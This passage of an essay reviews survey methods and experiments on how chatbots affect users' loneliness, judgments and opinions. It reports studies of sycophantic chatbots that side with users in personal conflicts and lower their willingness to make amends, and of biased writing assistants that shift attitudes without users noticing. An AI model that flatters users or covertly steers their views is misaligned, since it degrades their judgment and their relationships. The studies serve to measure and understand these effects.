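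Smith, Whalley and Wilcox's *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?* reports that in one of those programmes, participants' opinions did track how well they were doing afterwards and how much their situation had improved since before it began. The first pattern resembles response substitution. The second is the before-and-after comparison that Ruth makes when her mood goes from 5 to 7.

Judging the effects of a chatbot habit is probably more like judging the effects of a job programme than those of a seven-minute video. Someone who has just watched a video can remember what she knew ten minutes ago, and little else has happened since. To judge how her chatbot habit has changed her, Ruth would have to imagine how she would be now if she had spent months of evenings some other way.

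### Remembering an earlier self

A user may take a shortcut and recall how lonely she was before she had the chatbot, rather than guess how lonely she would be now without it. But people partly reconstruct such memories from their theories about how they ought to have changed.

*Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had*, a 1984 paper by the psychologists Michael Conway and Michael Ross, showed that people can overestimate how much they have improved because they misremember where they started. Students who had taken a study skills course remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time. This made the course look effective, although their grades were no better than those of students on the waiting list.

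Graham and Coppock cite later studies in which people exaggerated how much their personalities had improved over the years, and others in which people made the opposite error, remembering their past attitudes as closer to their present ones than they were. The students who forgot they had changed their minds about busing made this second error. A common explanation for both errors is that people expect a course to improve them and their opinions to stay the same, and they adjust their memories of the past to match.

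If Ruth believes that talking to a chatbot helps, she may remember last winter as lonelier than it was. If she has just read that chatbots isolate people, she may remember it as less lonely than it was. She could therefore report opposite changes on two different days, even if she was equally lonely on both.

### Rewriting a question about loneliness

A survey might ask, "Has using the chatbot made you more lonely, less lonely, or neither?" In the counterfactual format, this becomes two questions:

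1. "How lonely have you felt over the past week, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (extremely)?"
2. "Suppose you had not used a chatbot at all in the past three months. How lonely would you have felt over the past week, from 0 to 10?"

Suppose Ruth answers 4 and 6. The 4 is a state report, which is useful whatever its cause. The difference, −2, shows that Ruth believes the chatbot has made her two points less lonely. The change question would have recorded only "less lonely", and she might have given that answer just because she isn't very lonely or is fond of the chatbot.

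But the 6 is still a guess, and regular phone calls to her sister might have left her at 3. The second question also doesn't specify what users should imagine doing instead, so they may make different comparisons. Averaging over thousands of users would not help if most of them believed that talking to something is better than talking to nobody.

Researchers could check the guesses by adding both questions to an experiment. In the deactivation study by Zhao and colleagues, for example, they could have asked the people who gave up AI for one day how lonely they would have been after two weeks without it. They could then have compared those guesses with how lonely the people who gave it up for two weeks said they were.

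## How do answering habits distort ratings?

Ruth is less likely to answer a different question if researchers ask how lonely she is instead of how the chatbot has changed her. But she still has to turn a feeling into a number or a tick in a box, and people have answering habits that have little to do with the question and produce systematic error. Some agree with almost any statement. Others shade their answers to look better, or pick the middle of the scale because it is easy.

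### Agreeing with anything

*Acquiescence* is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. The psychologist Jon Krosnick explained it as a form of *satisficing*, or settling for an answer that is good enough. To answer carefully, a respondent has to work out what the question means, search their memory, form a judgment and match it to one of the options. By the fortieth question of an online survey, they may think of one reason the statement could be true and click "agree". Krosnick expected people to do this more often when a question is hard or they have lost interest. Other researchers have attributed acquiescence to an agreeable personality or to deference towards the person asking.

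Suppose that 30% of users really do rely on their chatbots, and that 20% of users agree with any statement they see. A researcher shows half of the sample the statement "I rely on the chatbot" and the other half "I don't rely on the chatbot". If the habitual agreers rely on chatbots as often as everyone else does, the results look like this:

| | Agree that they rely on it | Agree that they don't |
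|---|---|---|
| People who agree with anything (20% of users) | 20% | 20% |
| Everyone else (80% of users) | 24% | 56% |
| Total | 44% | 76% |

The totals should add up to 100%, because each user either relies on the chatbot or doesn't. They add up to 120% because 20% of users agree with anything. Subtracting these users from the 44% who agreed with the first statement leaves 24% of all users, which is 30% of the 80% who answered properly. If the researcher had used only the first statement, she would have overestimated reliance by almost half.

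Acquiescence can also make two unrelated things look related. Suppose 30% of users are lonely, loneliness is unrelated to reliance, and the survey also includes the statement "I feel lonely". The same 20% agree with both statements, which alone produces a correlation of about .32. A researcher could easily mistake this for evidence that lonely people rely more on chatbots.

Hill and Roberts (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, corrected a study from 2023 in which they had compared opposite versions of statements about politics. Some respondents, for example, read that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump, and others that he had not. Without acquiescence, the share accepting the first version should equal the share rejecting the second. Across the American items about the 2016 election, the first share was about 15 percentage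 points higher. (The same gap in the example about reliance is 20 points, since 44% agree with the first statement and 24% disagree with the second.)

Hill and Roberts originally reported that less educated people acquiesced more, as earlier researchers had found. But they hadn't noticed that the survey company had recorded the education of 14 respondents as −3105. With the error corrected, the most educated people seemed to acquiesce most.

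To find out why, Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein repeated the experiment in August 2025 with two online panels (*Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, 2026). On the platform that Hill and Roberts had used, the gap between versions averaged about 12 points and was again largest among people who reported postgraduate degrees. On a higher-quality panel, the gap averaged about 5 points and did not vary with education. Cruz and colleagues concluded that the odd result came from inattentive and dishonest respondents, some of whom had probably invented their degrees. Dropping everyone who failed an attention check weakened the pattern but did not remove it.

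Chatbot researchers should worry about this because heavy users of companion chatbots are also a small group that people might pretend to belong to so they can take a paid survey. Someone who does that and then agrees with every statement will look like a user whose life the chatbot has greatly changed.

The simplest remedy is to avoid asking people whether they agree with statements. An *item-specific* question, such as "How much do you rely on the chatbot?" with answers from "not at all" to "completely", gives respondents nothing to agree with. Cruz and colleagues prefer showing people both versions of a claim and asking which is more likely to be true. If a researcher needs to use an existing agree-disagree questionnaire, she can make it *balanced* by reversing half of the statements, so that someone who agrees with everything scores in the middle instead of at the top. This reduces the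 error but doesn't remove it, and some respondents will overlook the word "not" in the reversed statements.

### Looking good

*Social desirability bias* is the tendency to give answers that make one look good, to others or to oneself. The psychologist Delroy Paulhus distinguished *impression management*, in which people adjust their answers for an audience, from *self-deception*, in which they believe their own flattering answers. If Ruth tells an interviewer that she talks to a chatbot for ten minutes a night when she knows it is an hour, she is managing an impression. If she believes it is ten minutes, she is deceiving herself, and an anonymous questionnaire won't make her answer more accurate.

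*The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies that checked people's answers against evidence about the same individuals. In one study, 85% of Ugandan businesses that had evaded tax denied it. Norwegians' answers about whether they had voted were much more accurate, matching the official register 96% of the time over five decades of election surveys. Most of the errors were false claims of having voted.

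Misreporting also depends on the setting. When researchers randomly assigned Norwegians to a telephone or web survey after a 2019 local election, 4.2% of telephone respondents and 2.8% of web respondents said they had voted when they had not. In a 2007 review of research on sensitive questions, Roger Tourangeau and Ting Yan concluded that misreporting depends largely on the situation, including whether the respondent has anything embarrassing to report.

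Researchers can't check answers about loneliness or attachment to a chatbot in the same way, because no register records these feelings. They can at least ask which answers a user would find embarrassing.

### Which answers would embarrass a chatbot user?

People who use chatbots for company probably understate their attachment. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), an interview study of young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions, one participant felt ashamed after watching videos that mocked people like her. Another kept the relationship secret to avoid being judged. *Digital Companionship* (2025) also found that shame was common among its interviewees. People who agree to an interview about an AI partner are presumably among the less secretive users.

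The same shame could make users *overstate* the benefits. Someone who keeps up a habit that other people mock has a reason to tell herself that it helps. If so, a survey would undercount the people who use chatbots for company and overstate how much the ones it counted benefit. This is a guess, but the possibility means a researcher can't correct for embarrassment by shifting every answer in the same direction.

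*The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when they described their relationship with their chatbot in their own words. Some may have been reluctant to select companionship as their main reason. But the two answers don't necessarily conflict, because a person who mainly wants entertainment can still think of a character as a friend.

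Students have reasons to understate how much they rely on AI. Most of the 19 computing students interviewed for *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026) said they hid their AI use from classmates and instructors, sometimes by closing tabs or dimming the screen. University of Chicago researchers Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas tried to measure this reluctance by asking undergraduates about their own AI use and that of their peers. According to the university's *Are students hiding their AI use*, about 60% of students said they used AI, but they estimated that 90% of their peers did. The researchers argue that the two figures should be about the same, since every student is also somebody's peer. Most students in a follow-up survey attributed the gap to shame and the fear of seeming incompetent.

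But students could also be overestimating how much their peers use AI, as they often do with drinking. In a lecture, a whole row can see one open ChatGPT window, while nobody notices the students who aren't using it. The Hechinger Report, an education news site, gives the sample as 338 and describes the second figure differently, writing that 90% of students believed the *average* student uses AI. If that was the question, the figures don't conflict, because when 60% of students use AI, the 90% are right that the average student does.

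*Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) reports almost no gap at a liberal arts college. The 474 students surveyed thought, on average, that 64.5% of their peers regularly used AI for schoolwork, and 62.0% said they used it at least occasionally themselves. The questions differ here too, and occasional use is easier to admit to than regular use. Neither study can separate embarrassment about one's own habits from mistakes about other people's.

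Workers face pressure both to hide their use of AI and to exaggerate their knowledge of it. *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*, from the software company Atlassian, describes the company's experiment with nearly 1,000 American office workers. Participants were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend a hypothetical colleague for a prominent project if the colleague had disclosed using AI, even though the work was identical. Fortune's *Workers are lying less about AI* (2026) covers a survey of 2,037 American workers by WalkMe, which sells AI software. In that survey, 28.3% admitted to having pretended to know about AI in a meeting, down from 45.2% a year earlier. The drop could mean that fewer people pretend or that fewer admit it, because questions about lying are themselves sensitive.

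### Hiding an answer in a list

A *list experiment* lets people answer a sensitive question without revealing their own answer. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many users have told a chatbot that they love it. She gives one random group three harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle", and asks only how many of them are true. A second group gets the same three statements plus "I have told a chatbot that I love it". If the first group reports 1.80 true statements on average and the second reports 1.95, the share who have said it is

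1.95 − 1.80 = 0.15, or 15%

Nobody has admitted anything, because a person who answers "two" could mean any two statements.

This method gives a much less precise estimate than a direct question, because differences in who owns a bicycle add noise to an estimate about love. With 1,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of 0.9 statements, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 23%. If the same 2,000 people had answered a direct question and 15% had said yes, the interval would have been about 13% to 17%.

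*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) used this method to study AI use among paid research participants on the platform Prolific. The researchers asked 504 people directly whether they had ever used AI to help complete a Prolific study, and 11.3% said yes (95% confidence interval 8.7% to 14.3%). Another 1,996 people answered lists, which gave an estimate of 14.2% (9.7% to 18.7%). The difference of about 3 points could easily be due to chance, but it is also compatible with about 8 points of underreporting. Based on the widths of the intervals, the lists would have needed about 5,200 people to match the precision of the direct question, even though each person answered two lists to reduce noise.

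Both figures may be far too low. Sehgal and colleagues also examined the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and found that 68.4% had used it for help with a study at least once. About 63% of the people in the survey were weekly users. If those weekly users behaved like the 408, at least 43% of everyone surveyed had used AI for help with a study.

The 408 were experienced workers who had volunteered their records, so they may not resemble the others. They had used ChatGPT in only 1% of the studies they took part in, and such rare use would be easy to forget. A list experiment hides each person's answer from the researchers, which can protect people who remember something but don't want to admit it. It can't recover what they have forgotten, and it doesn't address self-deception, because Ruth still knows her own answer.

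Lists can introduce errors of their own. Bursztyn and colleagues found only two studies that compared list experiments with records of what each person had done, and in both the lists were less accurate than direct questions. Some respondents were apparently confused, and others seem to have given a reasonable-looking number without counting.

### Choosing the middle

*Midpoint responding* means choosing the middle of a scale for reasons other than holding a middle position. If a researcher asks Ruth how much she agrees that the chatbot has made her a better judge of people, she may well have no idea, and choosing "neither agree nor disagree" lets her move on without saying so.

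Patrick Sturgis, Caroline Roberts and Patten Smith asked respondents who had chosen the midpoint of a rating scale whether they held a neutral opinion or had no opinion. In their 2014 paper, they reported that the great majority had no opinion. They called these answers "face-saving don't knows" and found that moving them into a separate category changed the surveys' results.

Midpoint responding makes differences between groups look smaller. Suppose chatbot users and a control group truly differ by 0.5 points on a scale, but 30% of the people in each group always choose the middle. Those people contribute no difference at all, so the researcher observes

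0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.35

This assumes that the 30% would otherwise have answered like everyone else. Converting the result to standard deviations recovers part of the loss, because scores also vary less when many people give the same answer. If the groups' true averages are near the middle of the scale, a true effect of 0.5 standard deviations shows up as about 0.42.

Removing the midpoint would force Ruth to pick a side. If she has no opinion, her choice would be close to random, or she might agree out of acquiescence. Removing the midpoint would also force inaccurate answers from users who really are in the middle, such as those whose mood is neither good nor bad or those whom the chatbot has not changed.

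It is usually better to keep the midpoint and add a separate "don't know" option, or to ask people who choose the middle what they meant. A "don't know" option also has a drawback, since it lets people who could have answered avoid doing so. In the 2020 survey that Cruz and colleagues reanalysed, about 45% of the answers from people with no more than a high school education were "Not sure", compared with 32% among those who reported postgraduate degrees. Dropping the unsure respondents would therefore have changed the makeup of the sample.

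Researchers can avoid some of the problem by asking about things people know. Ruth is less likely to need a face-saving answer if they ask how lonely she felt last night.

### When the errors cancel

These habits distort simple percentages the most. If 60% of users agree that a chatbot makes them happier, that figure includes the full effect of acquiescence and politeness, and there is no comparison figure to help remove it.

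A comparison between two groups can remove some of the error. If *bias* is the average amount by which a group's answers miss the truth, then

observed difference = true effect + (bias in the chatbot group − bias in the control group)

Suppose everyone understates their loneliness by one point on a ten-point scale. A control group with a true average of 6 reports 5, and a chatbot group with a true average of 5.5 reports 4.5. Both reported averages are one point too low, but the half-point difference between them is correct. The difference between Ruth's mood ratings on two different days is also correct if she distorts both by the same amount in the same direction.

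Random assignment helps because people who tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, or who hide their feelings, are equally likely to be assigned to either group. In an ordinary survey, users and non-users may already have different answering habits.

However, the same habits can bias the two groups' results by different amounts. If 20% of people agree with anything, as before, and a chatbot raises the share of people who rely on AI from 30% to 40%, the researcher observes 44% in the control group and 52% in the chatbot group, so a 10-point effect looks like 8 points. Midpoint responding shrinks effects in the same way. But as long as these habits are equally common in both groups and unrelated to how people would otherwise have answered, they can't create an effect where there is none or reverse a real one.

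Correlations can also hide a bias that everyone shares. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compared workers' reports of using AI with the share of businesses using it, across 303 combinations of industry and European country. The correlation was .86, which is good evidence that workers' reports show where AI use is more common. But if workers everywhere had reported exactly half of their true use, the correlation would have been the same.

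The errors do not cancel if the chatbot changes the answering habit. Suppose again that people ordinarily understate their loneliness by one point, but that weeks of confiding in a chatbot make it easier to admit, so they understate it by only 0.4. If both groups' true average is 6, the control group reports 5 and the chatbot group reports 5.6. The chatbot seems to have made people lonelier, though it only made them more candid. A sycophantic chatbot might instead make users surer of themselves, so that fewer of them choose the midpoint. Their average could then move even though their opinions had not changed.

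Researchers can cause the same problem by questioning the groups differently. *Disclose with Care* (2026), a study of 188 people, found that participants tended to overshare when a chatbot interviewed them about a sensitive topic. If a company used its chatbot to ask users about their loneliness but a web survey to ask non-users, it could mistake the users' openness for an effect of the product.

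List experiments are usually too imprecise to solve this in a trial. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest contacting participants again later, in a seemingly unrelated survey, so that they don't connect its questions with the treatment. This also guards against demand effects. But it wouldn't help if the chatbot had made people more candid in general, because they would be more candid in the second survey too. Researchers could also ask participants at the end which answers they thought would look good, and check whether the groups differ, though people may distort that answer too.

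## Do users notice when a chatbot shifts their judgment?

Suppose Ruth leaves her sister out of a birthday dinner and they fall out over it. Ruth describes the quarrel to her chatbot, which tells her that her decision made sense. A researcher could now measure three things:

1. Her *rating of the chatbot*, such as how trustworthy, objective or useful she finds it.
2. Her *felt influence*, meaning how much she thinks the conversation changed her mind. This is a causal report.
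3. The *actual shift*, meaning how much more she now thinks she was in the right than she would have thought without the chatbot's reply.

Random assignment lets researchers estimate the average shift in a group. Judgment is well suited to this because researchers can ask about the dinner without mentioning the chatbot, so the answers can show an influence that nobody reports. Researchers can then check whether the ratings and people's sense of being influenced change along with their judgments.

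### A chatbot that always takes the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,405 people, on how sycophancy affects people who ask for advice about their conflicts. Their 2025 preprint of the same title describes two experiments with 1,604 people.

In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum, whose members had decided that the poster was in the wrong. Each participant then read a randomly assigned AI reply that either agreed with the forum or sided with the poster. Those who read the supportive reply rated themselves about 2 points more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than those who read the other reply.

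In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. The table compares the answers the two groups gave afterwards. The last column is an approximation calculated from the confidence intervals.

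| | Sycophantic minus disapproving | 95% confidence interval | In SD units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right (1–7) | 1.03 | 0.81 to 1.26 | 0.63 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship (1–7) | −0.49 | −0.75 to −0.22 | −0.26 |
| Quality of the replies (1–7) | 0.46 | 0.27 to 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Trust in the chatbot's morals (0–7) | 0.45 | 0.22 to 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Would use it again (1–7) | 0.61 | 0.33 to 0.88 | 0.31 |

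People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt more in the right, were less willing to apologise or make amends, and rated the chatbot higher. A company that judged its chatbot's advice by user ratings would have picked the sycophantic version.

Participants also wrote down their impressions, and some described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or free from bias. Cheng and colleagues found no detectable difference in how often the two groups mentioned objectivity. Neither chatbot was objective, because the researchers had fixed its verdict before the conversation began. But someone could rate a chatbot as objective and still know that it had changed her mind, and the questionnaire didn't ask whether participants felt influenced.

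The experiment had no control group that went without a conversation, so the shift is hard to interpret. Judging by the percentages in the preprint, people averaged about 5.2 for feeling in the right after the sycophantic chatbot and 4.2 after the disapproving one. If they would have averaged 5.2 without any conversation, the disapproving chatbot caused the whole difference by making people doubt themselves, but if they would have averaged 4.2, the sycophantic chatbot caused it. The ratings are hard to interpret for the same reason, since people may simply dislike a chatbot that tells them off.

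The researchers measured intentions but did not check whether anyone apologised. They also chose conflicts in which it was unclear who was to blame, so a participant who came to feel more in the right may have been correct.

### Does a warning help?

If the trouble is that people don't know the chatbot is flattering them, telling them might fix it. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested this with 2,610 people, who again discussed a real conflict for eight rounds. All of them talked to the sycophantic chatbot. Some saw no label, and the others saw one of three banners above the chat:

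- The *basic* label said that the chatbot was AI, not human.
- The *sycophancy* label warned that it might agree with users even when they were wrong.
- The *impact* label added that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The basic label had no detectable effect on any outcome. The sycophancy and impact labels lowered trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.18 and 0.16 SD units, and each lowered its perceived objectivity by 0.11. Neither made users feel less understood or validated. None of the labels had a statistically significant effect on how strongly people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues concluded that warnings may offer "a false sense of protection".

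Failing to find an effect does not show that there is none, so the researchers decided in advance to count a result as evidence that a label did not meaningfully help only if the confidence interval ruled out an improvement of 0.15 SD or more. The six results are below, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Improvements are negative in the middle column and positive in the last one.

| Label | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
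|---|---|---|
| Basic | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
| Sycophancy | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
| Impact | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

Most of the six results are inconclusive by the researchers' own rule. Only two clearly pass, the effects of the basic and impact labels on willingness to repair. The basic label's effect on feeling in the right is borderline because its interval reaches 0.15 after rounding. The other three intervals include improvements of 0.17 to 0.20.

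Even the two that pass do not rule out a useful effect. In the earlier experiment, willingness to repair differed by about 0.26 SD between the sycophantic and disapproving chatbots. A label that halved that difference would have an effect of 0.13 SD, which is below the threshold.

The contrast between ratings and judgments is also less sharp than the title suggests. The sycophancy and impact labels lowered how far people felt in the right by 0.08 and 0.09, not much less than the 0.11 drop in perceived objectivity. Only the drop in perceived objectivity was statistically significant, but its difference from the other two could easily be chance.

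Every participant used a sycophantic chatbot, so the experiment can show whether the labels made a difference but not how much the chatbot shifted anyone's judgment. The safest conclusion is that the labels did little to reduce participants' feeling that they were in the right. The largest reduction that any of the intervals includes is 0.20, about a third of the 0.63 gap between the two chatbots.

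Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warning labels affect what people think of the chatbot, while sycophancy may work by making people feel understood, and the labels didn't change that feeling. Users may also have thought the warning was meant for other people, as the third-person effect would predict.

### Writing with a biased assistant

Writing assistants that suggest how to finish a sentence can influence people less openly than a chatbot that takes Ruth's side. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Those given an assistant biased for or against social media were twice as likely as people without an assistant to write a paragraph that agreed with that bias, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held the same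 opinion.

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues then ran two larger experiments, with 2,582 people in total, on issues such as the death penalty and genetically modified organisms. According to *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, participants' attitudes moved towards the AI's position, yet most were unaware that the suggestions were biased or had influenced them. Warning people about the bias before or after they wrote made no difference. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, reports that most participants called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

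*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a later version of the paper, also reports that the assistant influenced people more than the same suggestions presented as ordinary text. Working an argument into one's own essay seems to have more effect than reading it.

In these experiments, users' judgments shifted, but they reported little influence and gave good ratings. The shift is a group average, so these results don't show whether most of the people who were influenced failed to notice. Suppose an assistant changes the opinions of 30 users out of 100, and 70 say it had no influence on them while the other 30 say it did. If those 30 are the ones whose opinions changed, everyone is right. If the 30 whose opinions changed are all among the 70, then 60 people are wrong, because 30 deny a real influence and 30 report one that didn't happen. The averages are the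 same in both cases.

In *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026), nineteen people wrote about social media with a biased assistant, then watched a replay of their session while an interviewer asked what they had been thinking. The writers felt in control because they could reject or edit any suggestion. One reported not being influenced, "because in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions".

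That reason is weaker than it sounds because, although the writers could reject any suggestion, they couldn't control which ideas appeared on the screen. Two writers who disagreed with a suggestion argued against it, so the suggestion still determined their topic. Another had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong".

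Bhat and colleagues also analysed the logs of 1,291 writing sessions from Jakesch's experiment. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people without an assistant, and people with the positive one wrote more about global connections. Chance had decided who got which assistant, so this is good evidence that the suggestions changed what people wrote about. (It is better evidence than the match between each person's suggestions and essay, because the assistant also based its suggestions on what the person had already typed.)

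The writer who denied being influenced may still have been right, since nobody knows what that person would have written alone. But another writer said a suggestion had "kinda convinced" them that social media did more harm than good, and several others acknowledged that their essays had changed direction. The replay may have helped them notice this, or it may have made them think the researchers expected them to.

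People also accept AI text as a fair statement of their views even when it gives readers a different impression. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals and then edited AI-generated versions until these reflected their opinions. They changed 23% of the AI paragraphs and preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases, most often because they thought it reflected their opinion better. Readers who didn't know which was which rated the AI versions 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, an effect most of the writers had said they would not want.

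In a follow-up with 669 people, showing some of them a disclaimer that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme had no reliable effect on how often they edited the text or preferred it. The writers may still have been right about their own opinions, because a hurried paragraph can understate what someone thinks. Röttger and colleagues measured how the writers came across but did not test whether their attitudes had changed.

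### When people do feel influenced

The clearest evidence that people can notice comes from an experiment on investment advice. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 Americans who had invested in shares to rank three unnamed drug companies as long-term investments. The researchers had picked companies that an investor could reasonably rank in any order. Participants then talked to a chatbot that argued for a ranking chosen in advance, and ranked the companies again.

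For a random half of the participants, the chatbot tied its arguments to their circumstances and values, such as their job, income and age. It used the same facts about the companies and followed the same sequence of arguments for everyone. (The experiment also varied whether the chatbot matched the participant's personality in its style of writing, which had no reliable effect.)

| | Without personal arguments | With personal arguments |
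|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Quality of the replies (1–7) | 5.92 | 5.86 |
| Correctness of the advice (1–7) | 5.38 | 5.42 |
| Felt influence (1–7) | 4.46 | 5.20 |

Personal arguments also moved people's rankings closer to the chatbot's, but the researchers detected no change in any of seven ratings of the chatbot, including trust, intelligence and likeability. With 120 people in each half, each comparison has a margin of error of about a quarter of a standard deviation, so the study could have missed small changes in the ratings. Still, anyone relying on the ratings to detect influence would have missed a large increase in changed rankings.

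Self-reported influence rose by 0.41 standard deviations. The groups that the chatbot influenced more also reported more influence. Participants who described themselves as less experienced investors felt more influenced than the others. They also tended to move further towards the chatbot's ranking, but this difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

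These participants had committed to a ranking before the conversation, and the chat screen showed it beside the chatbot's. They could still see the transcript when they ranked the companies again. Participants who had just swapped two companies could work out that the chatbot was probably responsible without any insight into their own minds. Unlike them, Ruth has no record of what she thought about the dinner before she opened the chatbot.

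Feeling influenced didn't stop people from changing their rankings, and there is no reason it should have, since a person can know that an argument persuaded her and be glad it did. The experiment can't show whether these participants should have been glad, because the task had no correct answer.

The shift may also have been shallow, because the personal arguments changed how participants ranked the companies but had no detectable effect on how likely they said they were to invest in them. Participants gave these investment ratings before and after the conversation. On a measure comparing the companies the chatbot favoured most and least, they moved 27.4 points in the chatbot's direction without personal arguments and 27.6 points with them.

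### Does good advice get good ratings?

A shift in judgment can be an improvement, as when Ruth misreads a tax table and the chatbot corrects her. Users' ratings would be more useful if people at least preferred the chatbots that gave accurate advice.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of one AI model. They told one to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be very sycophantic, and gave the fourth no special instructions. They then tested how often each version gave the right answer after a simulated user repeatedly pressed it to accept a wrong one. Separately, 200 people discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of the versions and rated it on five-point scales.

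| Version | Correct under pressure | 
|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% |
| Very sycophantic | 8.7% |

The most accurate version got the worst ratings. It averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the very sycophantic version, and 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the version without special instructions. Participants never saw the accuracy test, and the topics they discussed had no agreed answers, so they were not knowingly preferring wrong answers. They may have disliked how the accurate version disagreed with them, which more tactful wording could fix.

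Opinions changed in about 37% of the discussions, and Naveed and Fain found no significant difference between the versions in how often this happened. But people who talked to the accurate version moved more towards disagreeing with the statement under discussion than people who talked to the version without special instructions. In writing exercises with another 198 people, feedback from the four versions led to about equally good final drafts, as graded by another AI model. The less popular chatbot was therefore no less useful for this task, though better feedback may make little difference to a routine email.

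The very sycophantic version was no more popular than the one without special instructions, which already agreed with users a good deal. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found something similar in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. Their experiment also included a comparison with no conversation, which Cheng and colleagues' live-chat experiment lacked.

The study's 1,510 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger, how to divide savings between a safe account and a stock fund, and how much tax someone owes. For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned to talk to an ordinary chatbot, talk to a more sycophantic one, or go straight to their final choice.

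The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic too, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. But people who leaned towards higher numbers ended up 0.11 SD lower than they would have without the chatbot, and people who leaned towards lower numbers ended up 0.10 higher, so the gap between them shrank from about 1.03 to 0.81. The gap should have widened if users took the chatbot's considerations at face value, and 82.3% of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed predicted that it would. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was about the same as with no conversation.

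The ordinary chatbot also made people's answers more accurate in decisions that had a correct answer, by an average of 0.12 SD. This improvement is small, but it is evidence that a chatbot that flatters its users does not necessarily mislead them. Its replies also contained facts and counterarguments, and users may have discounted the flattery because they expected it.

This does not refute the experiments on personal conflicts. A chatbot can check a tax calculation, but in a quarrel it has only the user's account. The comparisons also differ, since Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a disapproving one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot. All these experiments measured effects right after short conversations, although other researchers have followed users of a sycophantic chatbot for three weeks.

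In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, participants rated the ordinary chatbot, which was the better adviser, slightly more useful than the more sycophantic one, by 0.07 points. This suggests that people prefer a chatbot that agrees with them to one that disapproves, but don't always want more agreement.

Participants also felt more confident that they had made the best decision after talking to the ordinary chatbot, whether or not the decision had a correct answer. The gain in accuracy justified at least some of that confidence when they were working out a tax bill, but there was no correct answer to check their confidence against when they were deciding how much to give a stranger.

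## What does asking people in the moment fix?

Researchers can't check how lonely a user felt on a given day, but they can ask her that day. *Experience sampling* means asking people short questions several times a day as they go about their lives, so that they have little to remember and nothing to summarise.

Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, Reed Larson and their colleagues developed the method at the University of Chicago in the 1970s, using the kind of pager that doctors carried. Health researchers usually call it ecological momentary assessment, "ecological" because people answer in their natural surroundings. In their review *Ecological momentary assessment* (2008), Saul Shiffman, Arthur Stone and Michael Hufford contrast it with the usual practice in clinical psychology, where patients visit a clinic and sum up how they have been.

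### A week of prompts

To study Ruth this way, a researcher could divide the hours from 8 a.m. to 10 p.m. into seven two-hour blocks and have a program prompt her by phone at a random moment in each. Each time, Ruth reports where she is, who she is with, what she is doing, how lonely, cheerful and tense she feels right now, and whether she has used a chatbot in the past hour. Answering takes a minute or two, and she receives 49 prompts in a week.

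Prompting Ruth at random times keeps her from choosing a convenient moment, and it samples her activities in proportion to the time she spends on them. Scheduled prompts, such as one at noon and one at bedtime, are less disruptive, but she can anticipate them and they always cover the same parts of her day. A *daily diary* takes the least effort, with one entry each evening, but she has to remember the day.

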